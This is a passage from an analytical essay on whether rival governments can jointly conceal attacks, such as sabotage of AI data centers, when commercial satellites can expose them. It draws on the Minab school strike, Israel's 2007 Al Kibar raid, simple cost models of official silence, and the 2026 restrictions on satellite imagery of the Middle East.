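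None of this produced a formal acknowledgment. Trump told reporters in June that "nobody did that on purpose", but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early July that he still said he had seen nothing to make him think the United States was responsible. In October, Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that the Pentagon would hold its report at least until after the November elections. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg investigation that found Pentagon staff knew within hours that the strike was American.

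### How far the two cases apply

In both the Ukraine and Minab cases, one government denied what it had done while its opponent publicly accused it and helped outsiders prove it, so neither was a case of joint secrecy. Ukraine published the Luhansk video and recordings of intercepted phone calls. In the Minab case, the video used to identify the Tomahawk came from an Iranian news agency, and the pictures of fragments from Iran's state broadcaster.

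If Tehran had wanted to hide the strike as much as Washington did, it would have kept this material back, and might have closed off the area and taken people's phones. The Planet images would still have shown a precise attack on a compound and supported Lewis's view that the United States was the likelier of two suspects. That would have exposed the attack, but with fairly weak attribution. The attribution would have been weaker still if two countries had not been openly bombing Iran at the time, because an explosion in peacetime would leave more suspects.

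The Ukrainian evidence gives more support to the view that outsiders can investigate without government help. Russian soldiers and residents on both sides of the border posted many of the important pictures without any government asking them to. Moscow and Kyiv could not have removed all of those pictures even if they had agreed to try. The launcher was easy to photograph because it traveled along public roads for hours, whereas a bomb inside a fenced data center would have far fewer witnesses.

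Both cases are also a biased sample, because people know about them as a result of successful exposure. An attack that two governments managed to hide would not appear in anyone's list of examples. Ukraine and Minab therefore show that outsiders can defeat an official story, but not how often they fail.

### When silence stops paying

A simple model helps to show how much exposure it would take to end a secret. Suppose a government has to choose between acknowledging an attack at once and keeping quiet about it. The model has four quantities:

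- L is the escalation cost of open acknowledgment.
- p is the chance that outsiders expose the attack.
- s is the share of L that the government still saves by refusing to acknowledge the attack after outsiders have exposed it.
- C is the cost of being caught concealing it.

With probability 1 − p nobody exposes the attack, and silence saves the whole of L. With probability p somebody does, and the government then saves only sL and also pays C. Silence pays if the expected saving is larger than the expected penalty:

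(1 − p)L + psL > pC

The numbers below are purely illustrative. They set L at 100 and C at 60.

| Chance of exposure (p) | Share still saved (s) | Expected saving | Expected penalty | Does silence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 90 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 52.5 | 57 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 71.5 | 57 | Yes |

When exposure is unlikely, silence is an easy choice. When it is nearly certain, the answer depends on s. Rearranging the inequality gives the point at which silence stops paying:

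p = L / (L(1 − s) + C)

With s at 0.5, the probability of exposure must exceed 100/110, or about 0.91, before the government gives up silence. With s at 0.7, the threshold is 100/90, which is more than 1, so silence is the better choice even if exposure is certain. In general, silence is better despite certain exposure whenever sL is greater than C. The exposure argument therefore needs evidence both that satellites detect nearly everything and that a government either saves little by keeping quiet afterwards or suffers heavily for having hidden the truth.

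Public exposure might end joint secrecy. A picture of a burned-out building gives hawks evidence to show in a legislature. If a leader tells voters that a battery caught fire and a journalist proves otherwise, the leader has to answer for the lie as well as the attack. The effect depends largely on what the outsiders have found, though. If they have a photograph of a damaged roof and no suspect, s may be close to 1, because there is still nobody to retaliate against. A fragment with a part number on it would lower s.

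More observers raise p. If each independent observer has only a 10 percent chance of exposing an attack, n of them have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Ten observers have a 65 percent chance, and twenty-three have just over 91 percent, which is enough to make silence a losing choice in the example where s is 0.5. Real observers are not independent, since the same cloud blocks many of their cameras and the same government may license several of the companies, so the true figure would rise more slowly.

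Both governments have to stay quiet, but they may not have the same amount to lose. Suppose the attacker has the values in the table's last row, with s at 0.7 and C at 60, so it would never choose to speak. Suppose the victim is a democracy that was hit on its own soil. Silence saves its leader less if the attack is exposed, with s at 0.5, and the penalty for a cover-up is larger, with C at 90. The victim does better to speak once the chance of exposure is above 100/140, or about 0.71. If that chance is 0.8, the attacker stays quiet but the victim speaks, which ends the joint secret. This is perhaps the best argument for the exposure view, because outsiders only have to change the calculation of whichever government has more to lose from a cover-up.

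The model treats p as fixed, but two silent governments can lower it by hiding evidence. It also assumes that leaders weigh these consequences in advance, when an official may deny everything on the first day and find it hard to retract the denial later.

### Whether exposure would prevent attacks

Some people would welcome the end of joint secrecy because they expect it to deter attacks. Their main premise comes from Carson, who argues that a government is readier to intervene when it is confident a rival will stay silent. In the interview with E-International Relations, Carson called this a moral hazard, meaning that people are more likely to take a risk when they are protected from its consequences. If satellites remove that confidence, a government thinking of blowing up a rival's data center would have to plan for the rival's public finding out, and it might decide against the attack.

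Research on how leaders behave offers some support for this. De Buchet cites work by the political scientist Michael Poznansky which found that decision-makers are well aware that phones and other communications technology could expose an operation, and are therefore more cautious about approving covert action. An early draft of *Cover Stories* (2024), a paper on covert action, cites a 2018 article by Michael Joseph and Poznansky for the related point that states should avoid attracting attention during a covert operation, since scrutiny makes the target or the media more likely to find direct evidence.

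Caution can also lead a government to disguise an operation instead of canceling it. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) points out that audiences can suspect a government without a photograph, by reasoning about who had a motive, which makes deniability harder than it looks. But in the paper's formal model, a government can get around this by pairing an effective covert action with a public one that does little, so that people credit the result to the public one. The paper's example is the CIA's 1954 operation in Guatemala. A government today might announce sanctions on a rival's AI company while secretly sabotaging its computers, so that everyone concludes the sanctions worked.

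Better satellites raise the chance of exposure much more for a missile strike than for malicious code, so attackers may also switch to cyberattacks without reducing sabotage overall. And exposure deters only a government that minds being found out. If norms shifted as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, so that states could openly defend sabotaging a dangerous AI project, the threat of a public accusation would deter them much less.

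A more serious problem is that exposure can make a conflict harder to control when deterrence fails. Carson told E-International Relations that a government which exposes its rival "surrenders control of a conflict", because it invites pressure at home. When an outsider exposes the attack, both governments lose that control without having chosen to. For example, a president might learn privately that a foreign state has destroyed a data hall, and decide to respond with a quiet cyber operation or a diplomatic warning. If a satellite company then publishes a picture of the damage and a newspaper names the attacker, legislators may demand a visible response, which hawks in the other country would also see.

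An attacker can still face consequences if the attack stays secret. Carson noted in the same interview that a victim can penalize an attacker in ways other than exposure, and has studied with Keren Yarhi-Milo whether covert retaliation can punish a rival and show resolve. If it can, it provides some of the deterrence expected from exposure without the publicity.

Publicity may even encourage more attacks. Austin Carson and Allison Carnegie have argued that revealing a breach of international rules can make other states doubt that anyone is following them. They found that the United States has kept quiet about some countries' nuclear programs partly for this reason. If a series of attacks on data centers became public, governments that had held back might conclude that others no longer were.

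Exposure may reduce the number of attacks, but it makes each remaining one more likely to start a wider war, so the overall risk could rise or fall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that secrecy allows ten acts of sabotage, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a war, for an expected 0.2 wars. If exposure cuts the attacks to four but raises the chance for each to 10 percent, the expected number doubles to 0.4. At 10 percent each, exposure would have to deter more than eight of the ten attacks to lower the expected number of wars.

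## The case that governments can stay silent about what everyone can see

Those figures assume that leaders have to respond once outsiders expose an attack, but governments have often declined to. On the opposing view, a government commits itself through its official statements, so silence can still work when everyone knows about the attack. On this view, s in the earlier model stays close to 1 even after the pictures are out, because a government that refuses to acknowledge an attack avoids nearly all the escalation cost.

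### How silence can outlast secrecy

Suppose newspapers print a photograph of a wrecked data center and most readers believe that a rival state did it. If the rival's president announces the strike on television, the victim's leader has been challenged in public, and doing nothing looks like giving in. If the rival says nothing, the victim's leader has no statement to answer and can say that an investigation is under way, putting off the decision until public attention moves on. Hawks can still demand revenge, but they have to rely on newspaper reports about who is to blame.

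Silence can also still signal restraint after the secret is out. In Goddard's roundtable, Schuessler summarizes Carson's view that a government shows how committed it is to keeping a war limited by refusing to acknowledge the obvious. Exposure may strengthen the signal, because staying quiet is harder when reporters are asking questions.

According to Winter-Levy, Carson argues in the book that states will adapt to social media and commercial satellites as they adapted to earlier inventions, perhaps by relying more on "open secrecy". This is more a forecast than a finding, since the four wars Carson used to test the theory all predate the smartphone. The last chapter discusses social media and leaks, and includes a short study of Iran's covert supply of weapons during the American occupation of Iraq. Carson told E-International Relations that Washington colluded in hiding Iran's role for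 a time.

The forecast has some historical support. Governments have long described covert action as "plausibly deniable", meaning that they can believably deny sponsoring it. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that this was largely a myth even during the Cold War. They call operations that are apparent but unacknowledged "implausibly deniable". Several American newspapers discussed the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. In the 1980s, President Reagan hinted openly that the United States was arming the Afghan resistance, and senators toured the border. Egypt's President Nasser sent a Christmas card to the people running a British covert operation against Egyptian interests in Yemen.

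By 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's involvement, from "deniable" ones, which might leave evidence of it but which ministers judged they could still deny in Parliament or at the United Nations. If Cormac and Aldrich are right, much covert action never depended on secrecy, so satellites and phones haven't put an end to it. They give the example of February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and non-acknowledgment helped defuse the crisis.

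But most of their examples come from wars on someone else's territory. Moscow could more easily avoid acknowledging the dead in Syria than it could have ignored an American strike on a Russian city.

### What publicity does to other states

Official silence can also affect governments that have no part in the dispute. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing violations of a rule can lead other states to break it too. Publicity can make states doubt that others follow the rule, so they expect less harm to their reputation from breaking it. It can also lead a neighbor that learns of a weapons program to start its own in self-defense. Carnegie and Carson tested their argument on how the United States handled intelligence about other countries' secret nuclear weapons programs.

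Their formal model has an enforcer with better intelligence than everyone else, a state that may be breaking the rule, and a third state deciding whether to break it too. The third state's choice can be reduced to four quantities:

- w is the value it places on one more state keeping the rule.
- b is what it would gain from having the weapon.
- d is the extra security it would get from matching an armed neighbor.
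- h is the probability it gives to the neighbor being armed.

It keeps the rule as long as

w > b + hd

With invented values of 10 for w, 6 for b and 8 for d, the third state holds back until h passes 0.5. An official announcement would put h at 1. Rumors might leave it at 0.3, and the enforcer could then prevent a second program by not confirming the first. But a sufficiently clear satellite picture could push h past 0.5 without any government speaking, and official silence would no longer prevent the second program. The argument for silence therefore depends on exposure leaving some doubt.

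In the full model, the enforcer hides a violation only if it can't persuade the violator to stop and publicity would lead the third state to do the same. Otherwise it does better to publicize the violation. Carnegie and Carson found that this prediction fit all 13 cases they examined. The United States concealed what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. It publicized the other eight, although Carnegie and Carson count telling other governments privately as publicity. They concede that other motives could also explain the silence about Pakistan.

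In the Israeli case, US officials planned for an open secret. In July 1969 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". A year later The New York Times reported that the United States assumed Israel had a nuclear bomb or the parts for one. The US government still kept its policy of silence. Officials had expected some news to leak, and they hoped enough doubt would remain to stop other states from reacting.

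Concealment can also weaken the rule, because states that know the enforcer sometimes hides violations may suspect violations that never happened and arm themselves in response. To conceal violations, the enforcer also needs to know more than other governments do. Carnegie and Carson left Syria out of their cases because the United States had no such advantage there, and they note that social media and leaks could give governments fewer chances to conceal violations. Their evidence for official silence therefore becomes less applicable as outsiders get better images.

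### Israel's bombing of Al Kibar

Early on September 6, 2007, eight Israeli aircraft attacked a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria with 17 tons of explosives. Makovsky (2012) reconstructed the operation in *The Silent Strike* from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. Six months before the attack, Israeli agents had copied some three dozen photographs from a Syrian official's computer in Vienna, showing the inside of a nearly finished nuclear reactor at a site called Al Kibar. The reactor was suited to making plutonium for weapons, and only North Korea had built that type in the previous 35 years.

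Israel planned its silence along with the raid. Psychologists who had profiled Syria's President Assad for the Israeli military argued that he might not retaliate if Israel avoided claiming the strike, because that would leave him what Israeli officials called a "zone of denial". Assad also had reason to keep quiet because Syria had violated its obligations by not reporting the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and any complaint about the bombing would have drawn attention to the violation. The site was remote, and the planners expected few civilian deaths.

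Syria spoke first, announcing the next day through its state news agency that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions on empty land and damaged nothing. In fact, at least ten workers had died. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria's ambassador to the United Nations kept insisting that Israel had bombed nothing. Israel said nothing at first. By late October it had admitted a strike, but CBS News reported that it still refused to comment on the target. Both governments were therefore hiding what the raid had destroyed rather than the raid itself.

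The commercial pictures appeared on October 23 in Albright and Brannan's *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria* (2007). The New York Times had reported on October 14 that analysts thought the target was a nuclear project, so Albright and Brannan knew what kind of building to look for. They searched images of a large area along the Euphrates that the American company DigitalGlobe had taken on August 10, before the raid. They found a tall building that might house a reactor, and a possible pump station on the river to supply it with cooling water. Their employer, the Institute for Science and International Security, then published a new image in *Syria Update II* (2007). It showed that by October 24 the building was gone and Syria appeared to have buried its foundation.

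The American government waited another six months to publish its own evidence, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Israel did not officially acknowledge destroying the reactor until 2018.

| Date | Event | Time since the strike |
|---|---|---|
| September 6, 2007 | Israel bombs the reactor | |
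| October 10, 2007 | Syria blows up what remains of the building | 34 days |
| October 23, 2007 | Albright and Brannan publish commercial images | 47 days |
| February 2008 | Israel and Syria begin indirect peace talks | 5 months |
| April 24, 2008 | The United States publishes its intelligence | 231 days |
| March 2018 | Israel acknowledges that it destroyed the reactor | 10 and a half years |

There is little sign that the commercial images changed what either side did. A Syrian Foreign Ministry official responded by denying that the site was nuclear, according to an Associated Press story reposted by Aggressive Dissenter Media (2007). Syria had already started clearing the ruins in mid-September, often at night or under tarpaulins, so the images can't have caused the demolition, though they might have sped up the burial. American officials thought the Syrians were hiding the debris from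 international inspectors.

Israel did not change its public position either. Its military censors restricted what Israeli newspapers could print, even though foreign media were showing before-and-after pictures of the bombed site, according to The Forward's *Israel May Reveal Details of Attack on Alleged Syrian Nuclear Program*. On the day Albright and Brannan published, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, met his Turkish counterpart in London and asked him to find out whether Syria would resume peace negotiations. Assad agreed to indirect talks, which continued until Syria and Turkey withdrew in December 2008 over Israel's war in Gaza. Israelis told Makovsky that the two sides never discussed the strike.

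American conduct is the best evidence that officials thought acknowledgment mattered more than exposure. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to reveal North Korea's part in building the reactor. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wanted to honor Israel's request for silence and protect nuclear talks with North Korea, and Rice won. A senior official said in ODNI's briefing that the administration had worried that if the news became public and was "confirmed by sources", Syria would feel great pressure to retaliate. The administration withheld that confirmation for six months after a picture of the building appeared in a newspaper.

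World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits public silence with preventing a larger conflict. That may be right, but the case doesn't establish it. When the United States disclosed the strike in April 2008, with photographs and a video, Syria still did not retaliate, and the peace talks continued for another eight months. Assad also stayed quiet after Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence*. Perhaps he would never have fought over the reactor, even if the strike had been made public immediately. He had already avoided a direct clash with Israel during its 2006 war in Lebanon. A defender of silence could reply that tempers had cooled by April 2008, as American officials believed at the time.

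It is also unclear how much the Syrian public knew. Andrew Tabler, an analyst who was living in Damascus, told Makovsky that people there believed the government and didn't think Israel had carried out the strike. Assad could stay silent partly because the images had persuaded foreigners but not Syrians. Al Kibar is good evidence that outsiders can expose an attack without forcing either government to act, but much weaker evidence that governments can stay silent when the attacked country's citizens know what happened.

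### Does the fig leaf do anything?

Reiter asks in Goddard's roundtable why the "fig leaf of public denial" matters so much if everyone knows the truth. Carson answers that denial controls escalation, but Reiter suspects that this is one example of a much wider human habit that the theory doesn't explain. People in a room often agree to ignore an embarrassing fact, and a politician's supporters can overlook a scandal as long as the politician keeps denying it.

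Official silence may have no effect of its own. Two governments that both want to avoid a war will probably keep quiet and also hold back from retaliating, so silence might be only a symptom of their restraint. Al Kibar and the deaths in Syria in 2018 can't settle this, because in both cases the governments had other good reasons to avoid fighting. The best evidence that silence matters would be a case in which a leader wanted to let an attack pass until the other side's boast made that impossible.

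Part of the answer to Reiter is that "everyone knows" is seldom quite true. After the Al Kibar images came out, intelligence agencies were certain, foreign newspaper readers had strong suspicions, and many Syrians believed something else. An official statement would have removed most of those differences. Even people who are sure of the facts can learn something from a denial, because it is a sign that the government isn't preparing to fight over the attack.

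Staying silent about an operation that everyone can see can also cause trouble. Cormac and Aldrich warn that half-hidden operations feed rumors and may raise tension over time, and they describe Iraqis who believed that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers. If two countries regularly sabotaged each other's data centers and never commented, people might suspect sabotage whenever one caught fire. A government that always refused to comment would struggle to convince anyone that it had nothing to do with a real accident.

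### Whether voters would punish concealment

Weeks's doubts concern democratic leaders. A leak can anger even voters who would have supported the intervention, because they may feel that their leader evaded democratic checks. Weeks points out that Carson's book has only one major case of a democracy intervening covertly without also running an open operation, the American effort in Afghanistan from 1980. Carson replies that wide press coverage of that effort made escalation harder to control, but also reassured hawks that their president was doing something. Cormac and Aldrich report a similar effect after the Bay of Pigs, when President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 percent even though the operation had failed.

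In both examples, the voters lived in the country that carried out the operation and could at least see their own government taking action. Voters in a country that has been attacked would learn that a foreign state had hit them and that their leader had hidden it, which seems much more likely to anger them. None of the exposed cases above involves a democracy concealing an attack on its own soil, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if China sabotaged an American data center and the president kept quiet.

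The closest evidence is how Congress reacted to Al Kibar. The administration briefed 22 members in September and October 2007. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that some lawmakers argued in The Wall Street Journal that October that every member should be told. In a statement listed in FAS's *April 2008 Intelligence News* (2008), Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said he had spent eight months pressing for a wider briefing. The senior official at the April briefing gave the duty to inform Congress as one reason for releasing the information. Lawmakers in a country that was neither the attacker nor the victim therefore helped end the silence in under eight months. But they were objecting to their own exclusion, which doesn't show that many voters cared.

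A leader can reduce the risk by refusing to comment instead of telling a false story. Cormac and Aldrich cite Perina's point that a government which neither confirms nor denies an operation stays neutral about the facts, unlike one that denies it. If a journalist later proves sabotage, a president who said "we don't discuss intelligence matters" may look evasive but has not lied, which makes C in the earlier model smaller.

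### When silence should fail

Governments are least likely to stay silent about an attack when the victim has nothing to hide. Assad could not complain loudly about Israel's bombing of Al Kibar without admitting to a secret reactor. The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria* argues that a zone of denial could not work the same way for Iran's nuclear program, because the world already knew about it. Most large data centers are also publicly known, because companies announce them, so a government whose data center had been bombed could complain without embarrassment. A secret military AI project, or one that broke an international agreement, would be more like Al Kibar.

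Deaths would also make silence harder, especially in a democracy, where bereaved families can speak to reporters and sue. Confirmation from someone with authority would have the same effect. After the Al Kibar strike, Israel tried to prevent such confirmation by briefing Egypt and Jordan and urging their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. To hide an attack on a commercial data center, two governments would also need the cooperation of the company that owned it, and the company's customers would want to know why their services had stopped.

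The two governments also have to understand each other. Cormac and Aldrich describe British special forces raids on Indonesia in the 1960s that were meant as a warning but did not have the intended effect, because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor. A government that does not recognize its rival's silence as restraint, or mistakes it for weakness, may attack again.

Silence would probably be hardest to keep if the attacks were repeated. Cormac and Aldrich, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, warn that a state can use ambiguity to make a series of small gains, each testing how much its rival will tolerate. Assad could treat one ruined building as an isolated loss, but a government that lost a data hall every few months would have to explain the pattern to its public and would have reason to think its silence was encouraging the attacker.

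## Whether governments can cut off or discredit the pictures

Two governments could stay silent about an attack much more easily if nobody could buy pictures of the damage. The war with Iran tested how far one government can restrict the sale of such pictures. From March 2026 the leading American satellite companies withheld recent images of much of the Middle East, and in April Planet told its customers that the US government had asked for this.

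### How governments can hold back images

The US government's formal power to restrict commercial satellite images is called shutter control. An American company needs a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to operate imaging satellites commercially, and the license lets the government order it to withhold images for national security. CJR explains that such an order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, which largely protects it from press-freedom challenges. As of May 2026, no administration had ever formally issued such an order. A 2020 update to the law narrowed the power by requiring that restrictions apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

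An order to black out one bombed data center would easily fit those limits. But the company's staff would learn where to look from an order that named a single building, so a government that wanted to hide the location would have to black out a much larger area.

A government can also buy the images. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available capacity on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail. A government could still easily afford the images of a single site. At LandInfo's minimum of about $810 an image, fifteen Vantor images a day would cost around $12,000, though exclusive rights would cost more. Buying every image would be harder now because there are many sellers, some of them in countries that would not cooperate.

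A government request with no legal force can be enough to make companies restrict their images, because they depend on government money. Operators get as much as 59 percent of their revenue from American defense and intelligence agencies, according to a New York Times investigation summarized by Рудич (2026) in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*. Planet's defense and intelligence work grew by more than half last year, faster than the rest of its business. An imaging expert quoted in the BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* said that "voluntary compliance" by companies with military contracts is sometimes "driven by commercial incentive structures".

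Other governments have made similar arrangements. Ukraine announced in May 2024 that it had signed a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory that Russia might use. Planet and Vantor, then called Maxar, limited or delayed images of Gaza and the surrounding region after the war there began in October 2023. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were "business as usual", except that this time the public knew about them. If Raymond is right, companies may have withheld images on other occasions without the public knowing, and outsiders cannot tell how often.

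### The restrictions of 2026

On March 6, six days into the war, Planet told customers that it would hold new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. Images normally arrive within a few hours. The notice, as reported by Space War, explicitly excluded Iran. The delay therefore covered places Iran was attacking, including the Gulf states where it struck Amazon data centers, but not the places the United States was bombing in Iran.

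Within days, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran to the area it covered, according to a March 9 note to customers described in CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. Planet presented both delays as its own choice. A spokesperson said in Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* that the company had consulted experts "inside and outside of government" but that no government entity had asked for the change.

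Planet gave customers a different explanation on April 4, saying the US government had asked all satellite imagery companies to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely. According to Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Planet withheld images dating back to March 9 and expected to continue until the conflict ended, but would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. BBC journalists with access to Planet's portal found that the cutoff seemed to extend across most of the Middle East, including Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

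Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's email. For years, Vantor has reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts. It can limit who orders new images or buys existing ones if they show areas where American and allied forces are operating or that adversaries are targeting. It was already applying these rules to parts of the Middle East, so officials may have seen no need to ask. If so, a government can get the restrictions it wants from a supplier without making a request that journalists could discover.

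The United States and Iran began a ceasefire on April 8, but the United States kept seeking more restrictions. On May 26 it asked the European Union to delay images from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites by 24 hours, and the EU agreed on July 13. Al Arabiya English's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) describes the delay as covering the Gulf region, but the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) sets a much narrower area. Its annex gives five corner points, which enclose roughly 100,000 square kilometers of open sea in and around the Gulf of Oman and no land. A one-day delay there can hide a warship's location but not damage to a building.

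The EU has since gone further. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, Williams (2026) found in late October that Sentinel images of those areas were also arriving a day late. A week later, AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reported that the EU was restricting its Middle East images to protect European interests from possible threats. These limits cover inhabited, built-up areas. The EU's satellite program rules have always allowed such exceptions, as Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* notes, but most users had never encountered one. The European Commission said the July measure would last as long as necessary.

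### What is still restricted

On July 5, SatNews reported that Planet had quietly lifted its restrictions and reopened its archive of the region. But in a November New York Times opinion video, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger described a blackout lasting "much of this year" and continuing pressure on the companies. According to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), the video described limits on imagery of wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon.

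Both accounts may be partly right. SatNews named no official or document as the source of its story, which appeared near the end of the ceasefire. American strikes resumed on July 7 or 8. On July 9 Рудич relayed the finding that leading American operators restricted high-resolution images of Iran and its neighbors. Blank areas also appeared far from the war, in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan and over Edwards Air Force Base in California. If Planet did reopen its archive, it did so only partly or briefly.

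The most useful evidence since then comes from Apollo Mapping, an American reseller that has to know which images it can deliver. In its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, published on October 6, the company told customers that for six months it had been unable to supply high-resolution images of some zones, including some in Europe and North America. It said these zones had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks as tensions eased. Some recent images are reaching the press, since Abdel-Ghani's own article includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on September 18.

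Reports from the past week still describe the limits as current. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), published on November 30, reported that Planet's restrictions affect Gaza and southern Lebanon. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) followed on December 2, citing The New York Times, so these reports may not be fully independent of each other. American companies are probably still withholding recent detailed images of parts of the Middle East in early December 2026, over a smaller area than in the spring. Apollo offers to check each location a customer asks about, which suggests that the boundaries are unclear to outsiders.

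Congress may replace these voluntary arrangements with a rule. The House intelligence committee has approved the 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act, under which the government would stop satellite companies from sharing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". That phrase comes from the committee's summary, quoted in Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. It is broad enough that a lawyer could argue it covers a picture of a wrecked data center where a company was training models for the military. The bill would also encourage intelligence agencies to use more commercial imagery, which would make the companies more dependent on those agencies.

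The provision does not appear to be law yet. Abdel-Ghani and NEWSru.co.il both say the committee asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draw up a plan to regulate satellite companies, especially those with government contracts. Even if Congress passes the bill, it will bind only companies subject to American law. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US government's Office of Space Commerce, noted that China could easily supply images of the same places.

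### Targeting or embarrassment

Officials say the restrictions are meant to stop Iran from targeting American and allied forces. The danger is real, because a recent image can show an attacker where aircraft are parked and whether a missile destroyed the radar it was aimed at. According to Рудич, data from foreign satellites had already helped Iran carry out deadly strikes on American bases in the Gulf.

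Critics doubt that American images made any difference to Iran. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used any American company's pictures, and Iran had its own satellite data. Several outlets reported that it was also receiving imagery from China and targeting data from Russia. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a delay but not for an indefinite hold, because a two-week delay already "solves the targeting problem". He guessed that the real motive was embarrassment over what open-source work had revealed. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, thought the aim was to limit what the American public could see.

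Lair's point about two weeks is convincing for aircraft and ships, which will have moved by then, but weaker for buildings, because an attacker who learns after two weeks that a radar survived can still hit it again. The timing of the restrictions doesn't settle the motive either. Planet first restricted images of the places where Americans were in danger, which fits the official reason. But it added Iran only on March 9, after its images had shown the extent of the damage at the Minab school, which fits the critics' suspicion.

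A restriction on satellite pictures imposed in good faith would hide an attack just as well as one meant to help rival states conceal it. A restriction would also be easy to justify after a strike on a data center, because the victim's government could truthfully say that pictures of the damage would help the attacker decide whether to strike again.

Even a short delay would have mattered in the Minab case. Planet's images of the compound became news on March 4, because the first delay didn't yet exist and would not have covered Iran anyway. If the 14-day rule had been in force from the start, newsrooms would have received no images taken after the strike until March 14 at the earliest. By then The New York Times had reported the military inquiry's findings. Investigators would still have had the video of the Tomahawk and the missile fragments, but both came from Iranian media, and the satellite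 images, which were the first independent evidence, would have arrived after all of these.

### What got through

Journalists soon found other suppliers. Some bought from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and others paid Airbus a few hundred dollars an image. Airbus told CJR that it obeys sanctions and export controls but would not otherwise describe its policy on the region. SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* describes the same shift among other customers, and *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* names energy traders, insurers and shipping companies among those who moved to European operators.

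Journalists learned a surprising amount from free images taken by the EU's Copernicus satellites. The New York Times used them to show how much of southern Lebanon's towns Israel had destroyed, and Bloomberg and others found tankers that were probably filling up off Iran's Kharg Island. In May, Reuters used them to identify a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometers. The destroyed areas, the tankers and the spill were all much larger than a single damaged roof.

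The most detailed pictures of damage to American bases came from Iran, which released them to advertise its strikes. The Washington Post started with these images when it compiled its list of 217 damaged or destroyed structures. After checking the images, its reporters could identify damage to individual objects, including several radar systems that warn of incoming attacks. BBC Persian, The New York Times and the Daily Mail made estimates in a similar way.

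Iran had no reason to publish pictures of its misses, so the pictures it released are a poor guide to how often its missiles hit. This selection doesn't undermine a count of buildings that reporters checked against other images.

Washington failed to hide the damage because Tehran wanted people to see it. If both governments had wanted secrecy, Tehran would have withheld its pictures too. The Post would then have had only Planet images that stopped in early March and Copernicus images too coarse to show a wrecked radar. A reporter might have noticed a change at one or two large buildings, but nobody would have produced a list of 217.

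### MizarVision and Beijing's part

China was the other source that Washington couldn't control. The Chinese company MizarVision uses software to pick out aircraft and radar sites in satellite images, and it also uses ship and flight tracking data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that images credited to the company showed the movement of two American aircraft carriers to the region before the war. Other images showed the number and types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies for supplying satellite imagery to Iran.

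It is unclear whose satellites took the pictures. If they were American, Washington could try to cut MizarVision off, but if they were Chinese, only Beijing could. Hu Bo, who runs a Peking University research center on maritime strategy, told Pekingnology that the images released before the war were certainly from American and European satellites. An analyst can test this from the picture. A photograph taken at an angle shows one side of a building as well as its roof, which reveals the direction it was taken from. That direction and the time of the picture give the satellite's approximate position, and the analyst can look up which satellite was due there at that time, according to published orbits.

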